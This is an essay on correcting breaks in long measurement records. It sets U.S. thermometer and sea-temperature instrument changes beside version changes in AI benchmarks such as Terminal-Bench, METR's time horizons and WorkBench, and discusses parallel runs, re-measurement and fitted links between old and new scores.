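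Regrading is close to what Karl and colleagues did with hourly temperatures. Both use a more detailed record to recompute the published figure under a different procedure. Regrading is easier because evaluators can keep the full output of every run and don't need a regression to extend the result from one model to another. But it requires them to keep that output and to run the verifier separately from the agent's environment.

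Version 4.0, released in August 2026, needed the most expensive option. The maintainers fixed 19 of the 74 tasks and removed 8 others: two that all the latest models solved five times out of five, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions were public, and two with unresolved quality or platform problems. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, they also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, after trial runs with very generous resources showed which limits no longer affected the scores. Choosing limits this way should also prevent some future breaks, because changing a limit that agents rarely reach affects few scores.

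Removing the two tasks would not, on its own, have required new runs. Suppose a model had solved 30 of the 74 tasks, or 40.5%, including the two that everyone solves. Without those two it has 28 of 72, or 38.9%. That fall of 1.6 points is a break, but anyone with the task-by-task results can remove it exactly by leaving the same two tasks out of the older scores. The new time limits and repaired tasks do require new runs, because no stored file shows what an agent would have done with more hours or clearer instructions.

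### Measuring again instead of adjusting

Neither project offers a formula for converting old scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers argue that benchmarks are software and need maintenance. A typical task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code. The maintainers believe large parts of the popular agent benchmarks are broken in subtle ways. In their view, benchmark builders leave known faults in place because an update means paying for a new leaderboard, and cheaper re-measurement would remove that excuse.

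Another argument for re-measurement, which they do not make, is that it gives each model its own offset. A fitted link requires assuming that the change affected every model alike, and Parupudi's results show how risky that assumption can be.

Rerunning models on Terminal-Bench costs money. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, puts the price of that run at $9,600 in *Agentic Coding* and lists $1,300 for a run of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its table has at least 23 entries, so a complete rerun probably costs tens of thousands of dollars or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers help fund the leaderboard with grants, but few benchmarks have such support. Terminal-Bench also had five versions between May 2025 and August 2026, including two new task sets, so these costs recur far more often than breaks do at a typical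 weather station.

If a developer has withdrawn a model, an evaluator cannot backfill its results, whatever the budget, unless the evaluator has a copy of the weights. The only remaining option is to use a frozen version of the test, but the old test may not still run as it did. MLE-bench introduced version 3-A because one of its competitions, on recognising right whales, had become unavailable, so nobody can now freeze the test in full at an earlier version. Agent benchmarks depend on outside software and websites that their maintainers do not control.

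Freezing a test also keeps its faults, including tasks whose solutions are now public. Newer models are more likely to have seen those solutions, so the scores would exaggerate progress even though they are all on one scale. A laboratory that has lost both the old model and a working copy of the old test can only estimate the link between old and new scores from other models, or start a new record.

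### What the documents miss

About half of the breaks in the U.S. network are undocumented, so correcting only the documented ones can bias the result. Menne and colleagues found that documented changes tended to lower minimum temperature readings, while undocumented changes tended to raise them. An earlier version of the U.S. data set corrected only the documented changes and showed minimum temperatures rising by 0.090 °C per decade, compared with 0.075 °C when the program handles both. The earlier figure was higher even though a separate correction for growing cities had already removed part of the excess.

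Benchmarks could have the same problem. Developers have much more reason to report a verifier that rejects correct work than one that accepts bad work. If maintainers mostly hear about correct work being rejected, their changelogs will mostly contain fixes that raise scores.

Documents also list changes that turn out not to matter. About 850 stations in the network switched to the new electronic sensor, but only about 40% of their series show a statistically significant shift, though some of the others may have shifted by too little to detect. The earlier data set applied an average offset to stations that changed sensor, which was too large for the network as a whole. After the mid-1990s, cooling from later sensor changes happened to offset this excess in the data set's maximum temperatures. That cooling went uncorrected because the station histories had not been updated.

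Inspect Evals raises a task's comparability number whenever a change *could* affect results, so some new versions probably leave scores unchanged. Evaluators can use the number to find possible breaks, then run a few models on both versions to see whether scores need correcting. Treating every new number as a break would split records unnecessarily, and subtracting a standard offset each time would repeat the mistake made with the sensors.

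Wrongly judging a change harmless is more dangerous than the opposite error, because nobody then checks its effect. Terminal-Bench reuses old results after changes that its maintainers consider harmless. If they are wrong, the record has a break, but the old results aren't rerun. Scores can also shift without a version change. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports repairs to 28 tasks, and the faults it lists include outside dependencies that had changed since version 2.0 was built.

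Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a worse case from their own harness. They had revised its output format 13 times in five weeks, and they warn that unless the format has version numbers, analysis scripts will silently compare scores that are not comparable. In their most serious fault, two parts of the harness, written in different programming languages, had different values for the same default, and every failed script was recorded in the database as a success. Version numbers would not have caught this. They did not find the fault through automated tests or by inspecting the output, but only by going through the database records. A changelog can show when such a fault was repaired, but the date when the scores first went wrong has to be found from the data.

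## Side-by-side measurements of old and new weather instruments

A parallel run, in which the old and new instruments record the same weather a few metres apart, gives climatologists the most direct evidence of how a change of instrument affects readings. Peterson and colleagues point out that weather services often make such comparisons at only a few places and have to apply the results elsewhere. Norway, for example, compared shielded and unshielded rain gauges at more than 20 sites. The results may not hold at stations that differ from the test sites, which became a serious problem when the United States changed its thermometers.

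### A new thermometer for the volunteers

In the mid-1980s the U.S. National Weather Service began giving its volunteer observers an electronic thermometer, the Maximum-Minimum Temperature System (MMTS). Doesken (2005), in *The National Weather Service MMTS (Maximum-Minimum Temperature System)*, calls this the largest single change in how the network measured temperature since its start in the 1800s. The old liquid-in-glass thermometers stood in a wooden box, the American version of the Stevenson screen. The new sensor sits in a smaller shield, and a cable connects it to a display indoors.

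Colorado State University, in Fort Collins, kept both systems running four metres apart. In 20 years of readings, Doesken found that the electronic system read cooler in daylight throughout the year, while minimum temperatures differed little. The differences were largest with low sun, clear skies, light winds and fresh snow.

Those conditions suggest that the shelters cause much of the difference. Both shelters rely on the wind to carry away heat from the sun. In still air, sunlight warms the shelter and the air inside it. Snow adds to this warming by reflecting more light onto the shelter from below. Shelters of different sizes and materials will warm by different amounts.

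Other side-by-side readings gave similar results. *Comparison of Maximum–Minimum Resistance and Liquid-in-Glass Thermometer Records* (Armstrong and Wendland, 1993) found that the new system's maxima were up to 0.6 °C lower and its minima virtually the same. *Effects of MMTS on Long-Term Extreme Temperature Trends* (Kunkel, Doesken and colleagues, 2017) combined the Fort Collins readings with a similar series from Rutgers University in New Jersey, each more than 20 years long. The new system's maxima were about 0.4 °C lower on average, and even the most extreme minima differed by about 0.1 °C or less.

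In their 1991 study, Quayle and colleagues estimated the changes at −0.4 °C for maxima and +0.3 °C for minima by comparing stations with their neighbours, not by running old and new instruments in parallel. As Peterson and colleagues describe it, Quayle's team used station histories to find stations where the new system was the only major change. For each station, they built a local reference series from the five best-correlated neighbours that still used glass thermometers, and subtracted it from the station's own series. They then aligned hundreds of these difference series by month of installation and averaged them, which largely cancelled the noise of individual stations and left the average shift. The shift took several months to appear in full, which Peterson and colleagues attribute to wrong installation dates in the station histories.

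Studies of stations that switched instruments agree with side-by-side comparisons on maximum temperatures but not on minimum temperatures. The stations that switched recorded minimums 0.3 °C higher, but the two instruments read almost the same at night when they stood side by side.

### The length of the cable

One possible explanation is that the new sensors often stood in a different place. Menne, Williams and Palecki (2010) explain in *On the reliability of the U.S. surface temperature record* that installers tended to put the new sensor closer to the observer's building than the old wooden shelter had been, because the cable had a maximum length and pavements and car parks were often in its way.

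Quayle and colleagues excluded major relocations, but a move of a few metres towards a house may not have counted as one. Small moves should affect minima more than maxima, because the air is usually calm around sunrise and its temperature then depends strongly on the immediate surroundings. Part of the 0.3 °C could therefore come from the new position. The two university sites could also be unusual. If the position is responsible, the offset from a parallel run at a fixed spot is right for the instrument but wrong for correcting the station record, which also contains the effect of the move.

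The new positions also led to a public dispute. Volunteers organised by Anthony Watts photographed stations across the country and found many sensors close to buildings and paving. In 2009 Watts suggested that this had exaggerated the country's warming. Menne, Williams and Palecki tested the idea by comparing 71 stations that the volunteers had rated as well sited with 454 rated as poorly sited. About 30% of the well-sited stations had electronic sensors, compared with about 75% of the poorly sited ones. The study also compared all stations in the network by instrument. These are the trends since 1980, in °C per decade:

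| Stations | Maxima, raw | Maxima, corrected | Minima, raw | Minima, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well sited | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Poorly sited | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Glass thermometer | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Electronic sensor | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the raw data, maximum temperatures at the poorly sited stations rose half as fast as at the well-sited ones, the opposite of what the photographs suggested. Most of the poorly sited stations had switched to a sensor that reads lower by day, which outweighed any extra warmth from the buildings. After correction, the two groups have nearly the same trends. The photographs correctly showed that many sites were poor, but not how much this affected the trend or in which direction.

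The correction is incomplete. Corrected maxima still rise 0.11 °C per decade more slowly at stations with electronic sensors than at those with glass thermometers. One reason is that the correction program adjusts only statistically significant shifts. The shifts it does not adjust average about −0.1 °C in maxima and affect roughly 60% of the stations that switched, so they lower the group's average by about 0.06 °C. By the earlier formula for a single break, that would reduce the trend by only about 0.02 °C per decade, so most of the gap must have other causes, perhaps including the different locations of the two groups.

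### One average for 850 stations

Quayle and colleagues' two averages are the constants that the first version of the corrected U.S. data set applied to every station that switched. Menne and colleagues later estimated each station's shift separately, and the 40% or so that were significant average −0.52 °C for maxima and +0.37 °C for minima. The other shifts average about −0.1 °C and +0.025 °C. The average over all the stations that switched is therefore roughly

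maxima: 0.4 × (−0.52) + 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.27 °C

minima: 0.4 × 0.37 + 0.6 × 0.025 = +0.16 °C.

By this estimate, the constants of 0.4 °C and 0.3 °C were both too large, and the one for minima was nearly double the average shift. Menne and colleagues say this is because Quayle and colleagues had measured the shift at stations that had not been relocated, but the constants were also applied in the data set to stations that had moved when they got the new sensor.

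Even a correct average offset would have been wrong for many individual stations. Hubbard and Lin (2006), in *Reexamination of instrument change effects in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network*, estimated offsets ranging from below −1.0 °C to above +1.0 °C. Some stations had no detectable break, and others had one in maxima or minima but not in both. Hubbard and Lin concluded that it was not appropriate to apply the same constant corrections to every station. Some of the spread in offsets is probably noise in the estimates, but differences in sunlight, wind and position would also produce real variation.

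This variation limits what a long comparison at a single station can establish. Suppose the true offsets vary from station to station with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The offset measured at one randomly chosen station would typically differ from the network's average by about that much, however long the parallel run lasted. Averaging the offsets from 16 stations would reduce the standard error to 0.1 °C. Applying that average everywhere would give a good national trend, but the typical error at each station would still be about 0.4 °C, so someone studying a single town would need an offset for that town's station.

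### Ships and buoys

At sea, climatologists can pair ship and buoy readings taken at about the same place and time. Sailors used to measure water temperature mainly by hauling up a bucket of water, which cools through evaporation before anyone reads the thermometer. From about 1940, ships increasingly measured the water they drew in to cool their engines, and the engine room tends to warm that water. Buoys have sensors directly in the sea. Modern ships' readings are about 0.12 °C warmer than those of buoys, according to *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2017).

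This 0.12 °C offset matters because about 80% of measurements came from ships in 1990, and about 80% came from buoys by 2015. If every reading counted equally, this change would lower the average by 0.6 × 0.12 °C, or about 0.07 °C, even if the sea temperature stayed the same. The drop would be spread over 25 years and would not appear as a break in any single ship's or buoy's record.

Measuring such a small offset takes many pairs of readings. *Extended Reconstructed Sea Surface Temperature Version 4 (ERSST.v4). Part I* (Huang, Banzon and colleagues, 2015) uses typical random errors of 1.3 °C for a ship's reading and 0.5 °C for a buoy's. The difference between one ship reading and one buoy reading then has an error of √(1.3² + 0.5²), or about 1.4 °C. Measuring the average offset with a standard error of 0.01 °C would take about 19,000 independent pairs. In practice it would take more, because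 readings from the same ship tend to share errors.

Huang and colleagues describe a new version of NOAA's sea-surface temperature record that adds 0.12 °C to every buoy reading. The buoys are more accurate than the ships, but subtracting 0.12 °C from the ship readings instead would give the same trend. The new version also gives each buoy reading 6.8 times the weight of a ship reading, which is the ratio of the squares of their random errors. The UK Met Office found the same global average offset, but its corrections account for differences between ocean basins.

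The previous NOAA version had a trend of 0.07 °C per decade for 1997–2015, and the new one has 0.12 °C. The revision attracted attention because it largely removed an apparent slowdown in global warming after 1998. For 2000–2014, the new version raised the trend by 0.064 °C per decade. The largest part of that increase, 0.030 °C, came from continuing to correct the ships' readings after 1941, when the previous version stopped doing so. The buoy offset contributed 0.014 °C, and the extra weight for buoys 0.012 °C.

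The correction to the ships' readings rests on weaker evidence than the buoy offset does. It comes from comparing the water temperature with the air temperature that ships record at night, and it assumes that the true difference between the two has stayed constant over the decades. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption in a climate model, where the difference drifted by less than 0.08 °C per century. The air temperatures also needed correcting, because ships' decks have become higher and the air is cooler higher up.

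Hausfather and colleagues tested the whole revision against records that each came from a single type of instrument and so needed no correction for a changing mix of instruments. Records from buoys alone and from satellites both matched the new version, and both warmed significantly faster than the old one. The buoy match was expected because the new version relies heavily on buoys. The satellite match is stronger evidence, although the satellite record that covered the full period was not fully independent of buoys. Two of three records from Argo floats, which drift through the upper ocean, also indicated that the old version had warmed too slowly, and the third did not distinguish between the versions. The Met Office's record at the time was also too cool. Its successor continues the ship corrections to the present, and Skeptical Science's *The HadSST4 Sea Surface Temperature dataset* reports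 that it agrees much better with the others.

### How long to overlap

Peterson and colleagues recommend at least a year of parallel readings, to cover every season. If the Fort Collins observers had compared their thermometers only from June to August, they would have missed the low sun and fresh snow that produce the largest differences. Observers in Adelaide, Australia, made a far longer comparison, using a Stevenson screen and an older open stand side by side for more than 60 years.

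Comparing the two thermometers at Fort Collins for 20 years added little to the estimate of their average offset. Doesken found that the relationship between them had barely changed, even though the electronic sensor's shield had yellowed with age. The extra years are more useful for studying extremes. The coldest 5% of days amount to only about 18 a year, and many of them fall in the same few cold spells. Twenty years provide about 365 such days.

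With that many cold days, Kunkel and colleagues could show that the offset varies with temperature. On the hottest days, the electronic maxima were about 0.4 °C lower than the glass thermometer maxima, the same as the average offset. On the days with the lowest maxima, they were 0.5 °C to 0.8 °C lower, probably partly because of snow cover. Adding 0.4 °C to every electronic reading would therefore correct the average and the hottest days but leave the coldest days 0.1 to 0.4 °C too low. A record corrected this way would understate how much the coldest winter days had warmed.

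Kunkel and colleagues also applied several possible daily corrections to records from a set of long-running stations. The contrast between trends in daytime and night-time extremes became much smaller, so they suggest that earlier conclusions about it may need to be re-examined. Broad conclusions about national trends in extremes still held.

The U.S. corrections were designed mainly to make averages, not extremes, consistent over time, although people also use the data to study the whole distribution of temperatures (Guttman 1996, *Statistical characteristics of U.S. Historical Climatology Network temperature distributions*). The second version of the data set still applies the same adjustment in every month. Menne and colleagues acknowledge that offsets often vary with the season and the weather, and suggest daily adjustments as a future improvement.

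### Away from the test site

A parallel run measures the offset between old and new instruments under the conditions at one site. Peterson and colleagues warn against applying the result widely in places such as Norway and the western United States, where the climate changes over short distances. A rain gauge's error depends on wind, and a thermometer shelter's error depends on sunshine, so even a careful comparison in one valley may not apply to the next.

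The offset for one instrument also does not carry over to the next. About 5% of the U.S. network later switched to an automated system called ASOS. Menne and colleagues estimate that ASOS lowered maximum temperature readings by 0.44 °C on average, much as the MMTS had. It also lowered minimum readings by 0.45 °C, whereas the MMTS had raised them.

A parallel run also cannot reveal a change that affects both instruments equally. In 2002 a bus terminal was built just south of the Fort Collins station. *Temperature Continuity Study at the Historic Fort Collins, CO Weather Station* (Ryan and Doesken, 2014) compared the station with two others in more rural settings and found a difference of 0.3 °F (about 0.2 °C) in summer maxima. Any warmth from the terminal would have reached both thermometers, which were four metres apart, and largely cancelled out when the observers subtracted one reading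 from the other.

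## Running the same models on old and new versions

AI evaluators can make a fuller parallel run than climatologists, because they can run the same model on all of the old test and all of the new one. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, did this in January 2026 when it changed both its tasks and its harness. Some models' scores rose and others fell, so no single offset can correct the record.

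### The 50% time horizon

METR reports a length of time instead of a percentage. Human experts attempt its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

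p = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and β sets how steeply that probability falls as *t* increases. The agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* equals one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 as an example, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solves about a third, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest.

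METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls METR's work a key source of guidance on how fast AI is advancing. A break in this record can therefore mislead many people.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

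The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and left 102 unchanged. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own harness, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

The revision made the results for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon under version 1.0 to 2.3 times under version 1.1.

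METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been too far behind the leading models of their time to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR tested two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old harness before their developer withdrew them.

METR's release lists seven models with horizons from both versions, in minutes:

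| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

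The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days (interval 129–211) to 131 days (107–161). METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year. The horizon grows 4.6-fold a year on the old figures and 6.9-fold on the new ones.

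The faster rate isn't evidence that AI progress sped up between METR's two publications. The two trends cover mostly the same models, and changing the test did not improve any of them. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, called the faster rate the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI. The new rate may well be the better estimate, since METR considers the new tasks an improvement.

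The difference between the old and new doubling times may not be only chance, even though the new one falls inside the old interval. METR points out that this interval describes how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so chance should produce a smaller difference than the interval implies. METR attributes the difference to the added tasks, which come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating.

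### Separating the harness from the tasks

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both harnesses. The horizons, again in minutes, are:

| Tasks and harness | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 56 (29–94) | 94 (49–171) |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | 59 (27–114) | 78 (39–150) |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 (3–12) | 56 (32–90) | 116 (72–192) |
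| New tasks, Inspect | 5 (3–10) | 57 (30–101) | 119 (73–201) |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks (from 94 to 78 minutes) but raised it by 3% on the new ones (from 116 to 119). If the harness and the tasks each multiplied the horizon by a fixed factor, o3's horizon after both changes would have been 116 × 78/94, or 96 minutes, rather than the 119 METR measured.

As a result, how much of o3's rise from 94 to 119 minutes came from the harness depends on which change is made first. If METR had changed the harness first, the estimate would have fallen by 16 minutes and then risen by 41 with the new tasks. If it had changed the tasks first, the estimate would have risen by 22 minutes and then by another 3 with the new harness.

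Some of this may be noise. All four of o3's intervals overlap heavily, but they are too wide for comparing harnesses because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both harnesses use the same tasks. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to have the same result. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed.

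A better check is to compare the two harnesses task by task. METR did this on the old tasks for five models, the three above plus Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. If the harness made no difference and the five tests were independent, two or more significant results would occur only about 2% of the time. So the harness probably affected scores on the old tasks for at least one of these models.

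The change of sign is much less certain. A rise of 3% is too small to distinguish from no change, and METR reports no task-by-task test for the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% on Inspect, from 122 to 164 minutes, although its task scores did not differ significantly. If a horizon can move by a third without a significant difference in scores, chance could easily explain the gap between −17% and +3%. Alternatively, the wording of the prompt may have mattered most on the confusing tasks that METR repaired or removed.

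METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes between versions. That fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon barely moved in any combination. It fits GPT-4o less well, because changing the harness alone cut its horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and switching to the new tasks then cut it only to 5. The early GPT-4 in the first table was run on Vivaria both times, so its 35% fall must come from the change in tasks and chance.

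### Why a constant shift fails

Horizons grow exponentially, so the natural constant correction is a fixed percentage. The seven changes average a 4% fall on a logarithmic scale. Applying that correction would lower GPT-5's old horizon from 138 minutes to 133, when METR measured 214, and the November 2023 GPT-4's from 8.5 minutes to 8.2, when METR measured 3.6. The doubling time would stay the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change how fast they grow.

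A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven pairs does better:

ln(new) = −1.06 + 1.26 × ln(old)

A constant percentage shift would require a slope of 1, which is outside the 95% interval of 1.08 to 1.45. With a slope of 1.26, two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 2 on the old scale differ by a factor of 2.4 on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.26 gives 131 days, the doubling time METR found on the new scale. The steeper trend and the slope of the link are therefore the same finding, although the exact match is partly luck because METR's two trends use slightly different sets of models.

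The line still fits some models badly. It predicts a new horizon of 439 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 320. Using the line to convert horizons longer than that would mean extrapolating from the end where it fits worst.

The large falls in horizon for the two GPT-4s may reflect only a small change in performance. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI models and compared that difficulty with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A slightly worse performance in that flat range can therefore shorten a model's horizon a lot. Both GPT-4s are in that range, while most of the newer models are above it. If this explanation is right, part of the slope arises because METR reports its results in human time.

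GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can be used to test the link because it had an old horizon of 173 minutes but no new one when METR published its table. The fitted line predicts a new horizon of about 230 minutes, and the constant shift predicts 166. METR added the model to the 1.1 record on 3 February 2026, with a horizon of 237 minutes.

The line's prediction was very close, but this is weak evidence for the line. Its 95% prediction interval ran from 109 to 484 minutes, so a result of 166 minutes would also have been consistent with it. A fixed percentage increase would have worked too. Scores for the five models in the table from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards rose by 23% on average, and adding 23% to 173 gives 212 minutes. An evaluator converting a recent model's score may do almost as well with the average percentage increase for similar models as with a line that also has to fit GPT-4.

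The old value was uncertain too. METR had first estimated this model's horizon at 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. The line would have predicted 211 minutes from that figure.

### A mistake in the analysis code

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in the program that fits its curves. The program had penalised steep slopes, a common technique called regularisation, strongly enough to make every curve slightly too flat. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

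The error shifted the horizons of strong and weak models in opposite directions. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks that take a human 30 minutes. METR's formula gives it a horizon of 30 × 9^(1/β) minutes, which is 270 if β is 1 and 303 if β is 0.95. The lower β makes the curve flatter, so the agent's success rate falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak agent that succeeds at only 10% of 30-minute tasks reaches 50% on shorter tasks, and the flatter curve makes that task length shorter still, so its horizon falls from 3.3 minutes to 3.0.

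METR could repair this break by fitting the curves again without the penalty, because it had the pass or fail result of every run. It did not need anchor models or an assumption that the error affected every model alike. Other choices in the analysis matter as much or more. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. But anyone with the stored results can apply the same choice to the whole record, so a change of curve need not leave a break.

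METR kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" after the correction on 3 March, so readers need the date of a horizon quoted from version 1.1 to know whether it includes the correction.

The correction may explain why Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, got a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021–1.390) for the link instead of 1.26. Costa also fitted a line to seven models measured on both versions, but took METR's data on 12 August, after the correction, while the table above dates from January. If the correction lowered the new horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 10% and raised those of the two GPT-4s by 10%, with the old values unchanged, the slope would fall from 1.26 to 1.21. METR describes changes in these directions, but the 10% is a guess. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope ranged from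 1.126 to 1.275.

### How many anchor models a link needs

Costa also compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. Whether a constant shift appears to fit depends on the scale. A constant shift implies a slope of 1. The fitted slope is 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 when using the logarithms of the scores.

The logit suits scores that are bounded by 0% and 100%, but Costa notes that this alone does not make it the right scale. The interval for the logit slope, 0.79 to 1.16, also means the slope could differ considerably from 1. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more demanding reasoning, so the two tests may not measure the same thing.

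Both comparisons include too few models to detect small departures from a slope of 1. Costa calculates that either would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 models for METR's two versions and 23 for the two MMLU tests, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

METR re-estimated 14 models, and rounded horizons for the other seven are public. A fit to all 14 gives a slope of 1.27, with an interval of about 1.16 to 1.37. This interval rules out a constant percentage shift but is too wide to fix the slope to within a few per cent.

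Evaluators can estimate the slope more precisely with the same number of anchor models by choosing models whose old scores are widely spread. The standard error of the slope is inversely proportional to that spread, so doubling the spread reduces the error as much as running four times as many models. Weak models are therefore useful anchors even though nobody needs new scores for them. Evaluators who rerun only the leading models to save money get a good estimate of the offset at the top of the scale but almost no information about the slope.

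### The oldest models keep their old scores

METR's trend since 2019 uses the new horizons where METR has them and the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old trend's.

The agreement is weak evidence that the two versions are on one scale. The stitched record has three unchanged points at the start, lower values in the middle and mostly higher values at the end. These changes happen to cancel in the slope of a single straight line, so they do not show up in the doubling time since 2019, though METR notes that the points now fit the line slightly less closely.

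The alternative would be to convert the three old values with the fitted link. That would cut GPT-3.5's horizon from 36 seconds to 11 seconds and GPT-2's from two seconds to about 0.3. If the slope held over the whole period, the doubling time would fall to about 155 days. But the weakest of the seven anchor models had an old horizon of 5.4 minutes, about 160 times GPT-2's, so the conversion would extrapolate far below the anchor models' range.

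There is also a practical reason to doubt it. All 73 added tasks come from a collection called HCAST, but a horizon of a few seconds depends mainly on a separate set of very short tasks. If METR left most of those short tasks unchanged, the oldest models' horizons would hardly have changed, and keeping the old values would be the better choice.

Even so, the join affects any comparison between models on either side of it. The horizon grew ninefold from GPT-3.5 to the first GPT-4 in the old record, but about sixfold in the stitched one.

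### Two repaired benchmarks

METR's revision mixed new tasks with repaired ones. Two other benchmarks show what repairs do when the set of tasks stays the same.

WorkBench gives an agent 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, in a simulated workplace, and checks the final state of the calendar, inbox and other databases. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) corrected faults that had led the benchmark to mark good work as wrong. In one group of 56 tasks, the old test rejected a correct chart if its file name had a different end date. They ran GPT-4 on both versions, and its score rose from 49% on the old one to 57% on the new one. They attribute the eight-point rise to a fairer benchmark, and warn against comparing scores from 2024 directly with those from 2026.

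GPT-4's published score in 2024 was 43%. The other six points probably come mostly from the harness, which used to extract the agent's actions from free text and now receives them in a fixed format. The best agent in 2026, Claude Fable 5, completes 97.7% of tasks. That is 55 points above the published 43%, but 14 of those points, about a quarter, come from changes in measurement. Styles and Miller write that completion on the corrected benchmark has roughly doubled, but their figures for GPT-4 show that it has risen by a factor of 1.7.

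GPT-4 is the only anchor model for this revision, so the offset for a much stronger agent depends on how the faults affected scoring. The corrections affect an estimated maximum of about 95 tasks, or 14%. If the old test rejected all correct work on those tasks, even a perfect agent could not have scored above 86%. A logit shift based on GPT-4 would put Claude Fable 5 at about 97% on the old version, well above that limit. With faults like these, as with the faulty parser in the earlier example, the strongest agents lose the most points.

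The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows the same pattern with many more agents. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, even though people and language models had reviewed it thoroughly before release. In 16 tasks, the instructions did not match the verifier. Twelve had outside dependencies that had changed since release, and eight had environment faults or overly tight time or memory limits (some tasks had more than one defect). The repaired tasks became version 2.1.

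The team ran 19 agents on both versions. The best-fitting line is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

which is close to a constant shift of about four points. Individual agents moved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained 12 points, while the two weakest agents lost points. Buchanan and colleagues explain that most of the repaired tasks are hard, so making them solvable does little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. An evaluator who applied the fitted line would be more than seven points out for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the line describes the whole group well.

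Five tasks account for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Each went from a pass rate of at most 15% to more than 50%. One of them, a programming puzzle, rose from 5% to 80%. The old verifier had often rejected valid solutions. Another task fell from 53% to 37% because the old verifier lacked the correct answer and accepted wrong ones. An agent's offset depends on how it does on these few tasks, which its total score doesn't show.

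The offset can also depend on how much time agents get. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. An offset measured for a change of scaffold under one time limit would therefore be wrong under another.

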